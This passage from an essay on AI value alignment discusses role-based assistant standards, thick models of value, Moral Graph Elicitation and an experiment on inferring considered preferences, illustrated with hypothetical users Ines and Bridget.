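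They suggest that an AI should instead meet the standards of its role. A general-purpose assistant would aim to be a good assistant, much as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. On their account, good assistants do not assume they know for certain what someone wants. They respect the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and let those values change without manipulating them. When a choice is hard, they help the person make an informed decision and stay neutral about which option is best. They also refuse to harm others. The robot would then tell Ines about the milk because good assistants do that, and it would not first have to predict everything her ideal self would want.

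Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that developers already do something like this, even when they say they are training AI on human preferences. People who rate a model's answers usually judge whether each one is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they would personally like to receive it. Their ratings are therefore evidence about a standard the developers chose.

When an AI system affects many people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those people to negotiate the standards it follows. They argue that a single AI trying to satisfy all of humanity's preferences would face an impossible planning problem, that no developer with a realistic chance of building it would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that it would concentrate enormous power. Different systems could serve different purposes if they all observed limits that protected everyone else. People may agree on some of those limits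 even if they never agree on how to rank every outcome.

This gives Ines's robot clearer guidance than CEV does, but it still relies partly on ideal people. Where actual agreement is missing or too slow, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would use the norms that people *would* agree on, which raises Southwood's question of how far to idealise them. They also say that a good assistant might dissuade an angry person from acting against their "better nature" by hurting someone. To do this, the assistant needs some idea of what the person would want once they had calmed down. A negotiated standard can also be bad if the people it harms had little power in the negotiations.

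### Changing institutions as well

An assistant that served its user perfectly might still belong to a company with other aims. Edelman and colleagues give the example of someone who wants meaningful connection with other people. A social media platform records this desire as daily use, sells it to advertisers as ad views, and reports it to investors as quarterly revenue. At each step, the measure reflects less of what the person wanted. Edelman and colleagues therefore want to align AI systems and institutions together.

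Edelman and colleagues argue that the usual ways of representing values make this difficult. A list of preferences does not distinguish what people care about from habits, addictions and social pressure. Developers also describe their aims in written principles, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and those used in the training method Constitutional AI, but Edelman and colleagues object that words such as "helpful" leave too much open. If a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, an AI could help by giving them, by refusing so that the student learns, or by explaining the ideas without the answers.

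Their alternative is a *thick model of value*, which specifies what kind of thing a value is and how values support one another, but not which values people should have. When a user says they want to live healthily, an AI with such a model would find out whether they care about energy and enjoyment or about living as long as possible. The model can also include tests for whether a change of values is an improvement. For example, a new value might correct an error or omission in an old one, or someone torn between honesty and tact might arrive at a broader idea of respect that explains when each matters.

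This is still a kind of idealisation, but it proceeds by steps that the person can follow and reject. Because it keeps what Yudkowsky calls the distance short, it may miss conclusions that a person would reach only after changing a great deal, but Ines is more likely to recognise the result as her own. Edelman and colleagues admit that thick models are still mostly theoretical and have few implementations.

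### Experiments on considered preferences

One of those implementations is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed and Edelman and colleagues describe. A language model interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some participants at first wanted ChatGPT to tell her not to have one because of what the Bible says. On reflection, they paid attention to whether she could talk to trusted people with more experience and connect the choice to her own faith and conscience.

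Participants then judge whether a person would become wiser by moving from one value to another in that situation. The researchers combine these judgements into a graph and use it to find the values that people collectively consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its outcome were fair, even if their own value did not win. This is good evidence that people can accept the procedure, but it does not show that the interviews found what participants would want after much longer reflection, or that a different interviewer would have led them to the same values.

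*From Weights to Words* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment on whether explanations in ordinary language help an AI system infer preferences. The researchers recruited 450 participants online for a study of moral dilemmas and 449 for a parallel study of films, and randomly assigned them to three conditions. Participants chose between pairs of options, and the researchers fitted a model of each participant's preferences to their answers. In each condition, they compared a baseline model with an augmented one. They tested whether descriptions discovered by a language model improved the inferences more than an equal number of random dimensions did, and whether adding people's comments to their choices improved the inferences further. To make the comparison informative, they favoured new pairs on which the two models predicted opposite choices.

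The experiment also measured whether participants *endorsed* what the models inferred about them, which comes closer to measuring what they would want on reflection than predicting their next choice does. But half the participants in the moral study finished within about fourteen minutes, and half of those in the film study within about ten. That is enough time to notice errors in a model's inferences, but people are unlikely to discover so quickly that they were wrong about themselves.

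A direct test would record an AI's prediction of what each person would want with better information, give the person that information and several months to think, and then compare the prediction with what the person wants. Such tests seem to be rare. Ines would be easy to test, because she could learn what milk does and reconsider within an hour. Bridget could try her three careers in only one order, so she would be much harder to test.
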